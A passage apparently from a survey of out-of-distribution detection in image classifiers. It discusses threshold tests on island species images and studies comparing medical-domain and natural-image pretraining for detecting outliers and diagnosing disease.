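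They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of ID images, then measured how many of the island's outliers it caught. Detectors with a higher AUROC on the withheld species generally caught more. This suggests withheld species are a reasonable stand-in for new ones when comparing detectors, although 197 images are too few to distinguish between detectors with similar results. *CUBE* (2026) also reports better rejection of unknown species on both the Central American test and the island images, using evidence specific to each ID species.

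### Medical images

In medicine, the evidence also favours pretraining on images from the field, though they need not show the same subjects as the test images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) scores an image by the path that a diffusion model traces between the image and noise. A model trained on ImageNet detected outliers significantly worse than models trained on medical images. In a near-OOD test with healthy blood cells as the ID images, a model trained on about 90,000 tissue images did even better than one trained on blood cells. This advantage probably came from learning the general appearance of medical images, from the size of the dataset, or both.

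The choice of score can also matter a great deal here. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection in Histological Multiple Instance Learning* tests detectors on lymph node slides, with a dataset on spreading cancer as ID and slides of a lymphoma as near outliers. Some detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 60%, while two methods that model the ID features directly were almost perfect with every set of pretrained features tested. But the ID and outlier slides come from separate collections, so differences in staining or scanning may have made the task easier than recognising an unfamiliar disease.

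Studies of ordinary diagnosis have mixed results on whether specialist pretraining is better. *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* (2025) found that models pretrained on fetal ultrasound beat larger models pretrained on a larger set of natural images. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) found that DINOv2 models, which were pretrained on natural images, were better than a retina-specific model at recognising diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma, but worse at predicting heart failure and stroke from retinal images. The retina-specific model had itself started from 1.4 million natural images, so the study compared pretraining on a large general dataset with pretraining on a smaller one followed by specialist training.
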